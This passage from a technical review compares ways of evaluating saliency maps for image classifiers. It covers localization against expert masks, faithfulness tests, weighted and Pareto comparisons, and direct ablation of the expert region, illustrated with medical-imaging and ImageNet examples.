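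Such a figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, as a test with photographs of faces shows. Bang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise smiles in a dataset where hair colour nearly always gave the answer. The network was 93.6 percent accurate on similar photographs and 66.2 percent on a balanced set. Its Grad-CAM maps never peaked on the mouth, but the maps for a network trained on balanced data did so in only 26.3 percent of images. Someone who saw only the 26.3 percent might have concluded that this second network was also using a shortcut. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that a smile also changes the cheeks and eyes, which the mouth mask left out.

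Three networks trained on the balanced photographs were all 92 or 93 percent accurate, but the Grad-CAM map peaked on the mouth in 84 percent of images for one network, 39 percent for another and 0.2 percent for the third, where it peaked most often on the nose. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference. The mouth and nose are close together and Grad-CAM's grid is coarse, so a shift of a single cell may explain part of the difference.

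The Pointing Game and IoU ranked 195 ImageNet networks similarly (a rank correlation of 0.90). The scores depended heavily on the explanation method. IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, so networks are comparable only if their explanations come from the same method. Alignment with the annotations did not predict how well a network could learn a new task from one example per class, and some accurate networks had low alignment.

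Reporting average localization and average accuracy separately can also hide how the two are related. Suppose two networks each classify 80 of 100 images correctly, and each network's maps fall on the object in 50 of the 100.

| Prediction and map | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, map on the object | 50 | 30 |
| Correct, map elsewhere | 30 | 50 |
| Wrong, map on the object | 0 | 20 |
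| Wrong, map elsewhere | 20 | 0 |

If the maps are faithful, Network 1 errs when it relies on something other than the object, while Network 2 errs when it relies on the object. Jacovi and Goldberg describe using highlights to make this distinction in debugging, because a model that relies on the wrong region needs a different remedy from one that relies on the right region but still misclassifies the image. Cross-tabulating overlap and correctness for each image takes no extra annotation, since the evaluator already has both results.

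### Plausibility as a separate requirement

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 362 publications that introduced ways of evaluating explanations and sorts these methods into 41 groups. Its framework has seven requirements, including plausibility and fidelity (its term for faithfulness). The others are parsimony (brevity), coverage (an explanation for every case), continuity (similar explanations for similar cases), consistency (the same explanation on every run) and efficiency.

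Assessing plausibility and fidelity separately prevents a map's success on one from hiding its failure on the other. But the framework lists its largest group of metrics, with 119 references, under both properties. This group covers all comparisons with a known or annotated answer, so it includes both comparisons with a pathologist's outline and tests on artificial images with planted evidence. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that human annotations tend to measure plausibility rather than fidelity, which an evaluator who picks a metric by its group could easily miss.

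The word "requirement" also suggests that every good map should have both fidelity and plausibility. But an exact map of a model that relies on a scanner marker cannot be plausible to a radiologist, even though the map is correct. Dembinsky and colleagues partly resolve this by calling fidelity the most critical property for trust when in doubt. It makes sense to require fidelity of every map but treat plausibility as a finding about the model and the map together.

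### Separate reporting and weighted scores

The simplest design reports localization and faithfulness in separate columns, without a combined score. Both should be measured on the same network and images. Otherwise, a difference between them may be due to the network, as it could be in the DD-CAM study, which measured faithfulness on photographs and localization on chest X-rays. Separate columns leave the choice of method to the reader, which is reasonable if readers have different purposes but unhelpful if a hospital has to pick one method.

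A weighted score does pick one:

combined score = w × IoU + (1 − w) × AOPC

Here w is the share of the weight given to localization. In the lymph-node study, Grad-CAM++ had an IoU of 0.52 and an AOPC of 0.57, compared with 0.46 and 0.61 for SHAP. Its IoU was 0.06 higher and its AOPC 0.04 lower, so Grad-CAM++ has the higher weighted score only if 0.06w > 0.04(1 − w), which means w > 0.40.

That threshold has no medical meaning because it depends on the units of the two scores. IoU and AOPC both lie between 0 and 1 here, but a difference of 0.05 in one is not equivalent to the same difference in the other. A common remedy is to rescale each score so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1.

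| Scores used | Weight on IoU above which Grad-CAM++ wins |
|---|---|
| Original scores, IoU from EfficientNetB3 | 0.40 |
| Original scores, IoU averaged over the three networks | 0.44 |
| Rescaled scores, IoU from EfficientNetB3, all five methods | 0.35 |
| The same rescaled scores without Grad-CAM | 0.31 |

The last two rows show that the choice of methods to compare can also change which one ranks first. With a third of the weight on IoU, SHAP ranks first if the comparison includes Grad-CAM, the worst of the five methods, and Grad-CAM++ ranks first if it doesn't. The order changes only because Grad-CAM sets the bottom of both scales when it is included.

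Averaging ranks avoids the choice of units. Grad-CAM++ is first on IoU and second on AOPC, for an average rank of 1.5. SHAP is third on IoU and first on AOPC, for an average of 2. But this difference depends on including the averaged version of LIME, which falls between the two on IoU. Without it, Grad-CAM++ and SHAP tie at 1.5. Ranks also discard the size of each difference, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.1.

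More seriously, combined scores let good localization make up for poor faithfulness. Maps A and B from the five-region example show this when faithfulness is measured as insertion AUC minus deletion AUC.

| Map | Relevance mass accuracy | Faithfulness | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

Equal weights choose the wrong map. The harmonic mean chooses the right one because it punishes map B's low faithfulness more severely. But it would not protect a correct map of a model that relied on the marker alone. That map's relevance mass accuracy would be zero, and so would its harmonic mean. (ARCC is also a harmonic mean, but none of its parts uses annotations, so it does not have this problem.)

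Dembinsky and colleagues found no consensus in the literature on how to combine metrics; proposals include weighted sums and harmonic means. They also raise Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. If a combined score includes localization, developers have an incentive to raise it by moving their maps onto the mask, which is easier than making the maps more faithful.

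### Pareto comparisons

A Pareto comparison needs no weights. It removes a method if another is at least as good on both properties and better on one, and keeps the rest. Among the five methods in the lymph-node study, Grad-CAM++ scores better than Grad-CAM and both versions of LIME on IoU and AOPC, so those three are removed. Grad-CAM++ and SHAP remain because each has the best score on one measure. The result does not depend on units, and leaving Grad-CAM out of the comparison would not change which methods remain.

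Removing any method that another beats on both properties helps narrow a long list. In the comparison of explanation methods for object detectors, this removes D-RISE, because D-CLOSE beats it on both localization and faithfulness, and leaves G-CAME and D-CLOSE. Someone who needs to locate objects quickly might then choose G-CAME, while someone who wants to audit the detector might choose D-CLOSE.

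However, a poor method can survive a Pareto comparison. In the five-region example, maps A and B both survive. So would a program that ignored the network and drew the expert's outline, because no method could beat it on localization. Random error can also keep a method in the comparison, since a lead of 0.001 on one score is enough. Evaluators can reduce the effect of random error by treating differences smaller than the scores' uncertainty as ties, but they need another test to exclude maps that misrepresent the model.

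### Faithfulness as an entry condition

A stricter design tests faithfulness first and uses the localization score only for methods that pass. A map that agrees with the expert annotations but does not describe the model then gets no credit. For a method that passes, the localization score is evidence about which image regions the model relies on and is no longer used to rank explanation methods.

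Weight randomization takes little compute and can serve as a first test. In their reporting checklist, Sarpong and Commey say that a method largely insensitive to the network's weights should not, by itself, support strong claims about what a specific model is doing. They consider such checks necessary but not sufficient. A second test could apply the method to a network whose evidence is known, such as one in which part of the image cannot affect the output. A third could be a deletion or insertion test on the network under study.

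The third hurdle requires a pass mark, and few metrics have an accepted one. In the lymph-node study, Grad-CAM++ and SHAP would both have passed with a minimum AOPC of 0.55, but only SHAP would have passed with a minimum of 0.60. The choice of pass mark can therefore determine which method wins, as the choice of weight can.

Dembinsky and colleagues suggest comparing explanations with naive or random ones when there is no accepted threshold. This test may be too lenient. In the five-region model, a random order of removal has average insertion and deletion AUCs of 0.5 each, so its expected faithfulness score is 0. Map B scores 0.12 and would pass, although the best possible score is 0.68.

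On real networks, a random baseline can instead be too hard to beat. Wang and Wang removed pixels from ImageNet photographs and recorded the output of a VGG-16. At first, removing random pixels lowered the output faster than removing those that Grad-CAM ranked highest. They do not conclude that random maps are better explanations. Random removal leaves thousands of isolated holes, which may disturb the network more than the one connected patch formed by Grad-CAM's pixels. The gradient, Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet also scatter their highest-scoring pixels, and all three did better than the methods that highlight connected areas.

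To separate the effect of scattering from that of the pixels' information, Wang and Wang selected a large set of pixels with the highest Grad-CAM scores and removed a random part of it. This lowered the output faster than either fully random removal or ordinary Grad-CAM removal, so both the location of the pixels and the pattern of holes matter. A fairer baseline for Grad-CAM would remove connected patches of the same size and shape from random places. They also advise measuring the class score instead of accuracy, because a pixel that matters most to the correct class may matter just as much to other classes, in which case removing it would not change the prediction.

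### Changing the expert region directly

The designs so far all use a saliency map to find out whether a network relies on the lesion. An evaluator with an expert mask can also test this directly, by recording the output for four versions of each image:

1. the whole image;
2. the image without the expert region;
3. the expert region alone;
4. the image without a healthy region of the same size and shape.

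The fall in output from version 1 to version 2 measures how much the output depends on the lesion when everything else is present. Version 3 shows how far the lesion alone can support the output. Version 4 is a control, because cutting any hole in an image may lower the output. If removing healthy tissue lowers it as much as removing the lesion does, the test has not shown that the model relies especially on the lesion.

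For the original five-region model, removing the lesion lowers the output by 0.2, and the lesion alone produces 0.2. The two results agree because this model adds up its evidence, but they can differ in other models. In the variant where the marker alone produces 0.6, the lesion alone produces 0.9 and all three regions together produce 1, removing the lesion lowers the output by only 0.4 because the marker can partly replace it. An evaluator needs both results, since the fall of 0.4 understates what the model can do with the lesion alone, and the output of 0.9 doesn't show that the model can still produce 0.6 without it.

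This test addresses the question that clinicians care about most, and a misleading map cannot affect its result. Foreground preference is based on the same idea. The test has the usual problems of altered images, but removing a wide area of a standard shape would at least hide the tumour's outline. In diffuse disease, the expert region may cover so much of the image that removing it leaves little.

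The test also does not identify the other evidence. If a network does well without the lesion, a saliency map can suggest where that evidence is. The evaluator can then remove the highlighted region outside the mask and measure the output again to check whether that region affects it. This use of the map does not depend on its agreement with the expert.

### Fixing the question a map answers

A map and a mask may differ because they address different questions. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, propose that evaluators state the question first. It can concern one class ("why a husky?") or a contrast between classes ("why a husky and not a shih-tzu?"), and the classes can be specific or broad ("why a dog?"). Fur texture may explain why a network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but not why it chose "dog" over "cat".

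They designed four faithfulness scores for different combinations of these questions. For a contrast between classes A and B, the evaluator makes a map of the evidence for B rather than A and blacks out its highest-scoring pixels, from 10 to 90 percent of the image in steps. The score is

contrastive score = area under the curve of (probability of A − probability of B)

and higher is better. Suppose a network gives "sports car" a probability of 0.5 and "convertible" 0.4. If blacking out the open roof changes these to 0.7 and 0.1, the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.6, so the roof was evidence for "convertible" rather than "sports car". If blacking out the wheels changes them to 0.35 and 0.25, the gap stays at 0.1. The wheels support both classes and do not help to choose between them, yet an ordinary deletion test for either class would count them as important.

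The group score averages the fall in probability over all the classes in a group, such as every type of car. The table compares these scores with ordinary deletion for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, in the units that Elisha and colleagues use.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Contrast between two classes | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated Integrated Attributions | 11.4 | 25.1 | 46.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 14.7 | 22.6 | 42.6 |
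| Score-CAM | 14.6 | 22.1 | 41.7 |
| SHAP | 20.3 | 15.9 | 33.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18.5 | 13.5 | 27.6 |

The methods rank in nearly the same order whichever question is asked, so these results do not show that evaluators have been choosing the wrong methods. The winning method, which combines gradients from several layers, also comes from an earlier paper by three of the four authors. Groups score higher than single classes, and Elisha and colleagues conclude that groups are easier to explain, but the two scores use different formulas and are not directly comparable.

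The distinction matters more for localization. Every image in the Cheng dataset shows a tumour, so the presence of a tumour is not evidence for any of the three types, and a network trained on the dataset only learns to tell them apart. The outline of the whole tumour would be a natural reference for "why a tumour and not healthy tissue?", which the network never had to answer. A radiologist creating a reference for "why a glioma and not a meningioma?" would have to mark the features that separate the two types, which may cover only part of the tumour or include tissue around it. Similarly, Wang and Wang's corner pixel affects the score of "7" but not the choice between "7" and "1".

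### What studies report and what they should report

Of 32 studies that applied attribution methods to volumetric (three-dimensional) images, only 4 evaluated the attributions quantitatively. A 2026 paper on strawberry diseases withdrew its claims about lesions because it had no lesion masks to test them against. This was the right decision, because a few maps that look well placed cannot show that a network relies on lesions in general.

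Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution methods. The items that define the question cover the model, the exact output that the map explains, the features and any processing of the map for display, and the reference value. Those on the method cover how it represents and samples missing features, its mathematical guarantees, and the random seeds and approximation error. For evidence, they ask for a sanity check, at least one faithfulness score, at least one stability score (how much the map changes when the image changes slightly) and the known weaknesses that apply.

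None of the ten items concerns expert masks, so a study that compares maps with annotations needs to add several details. The designs above suggest which matter most.

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The question the map answers, and the instructions given to annotators | The map and the mask may concern different evidence |
| The share of the image inside the mask, and agreement between annotators | Large regions are easy to hit, and experts draw different outlines |
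| Localization for a uniform map and a central point on the same images | A score means little without a simple comparison |
| Faithfulness with at least two replacement values, and with random patches of similar shape | The ranking may depend on how the evaluator alters the image |
| The output with only the expert region, without it, and without a matched healthy region | These results test the model's reliance without using a map |
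| Localization separately for correct and wrong predictions | Averages can hide where the network looks when it fails |
| Results for several retrained networks | A single network may be unusual |

For map A in the five-region example, such a report would list the low localization score alongside the model's output when only the lesion is shown (0.2) and when the lesion is removed (0.8). A radiologist could then see that the map misses the lesion because the model makes little use of it, and that a different explanation method would not make the model safer to use.
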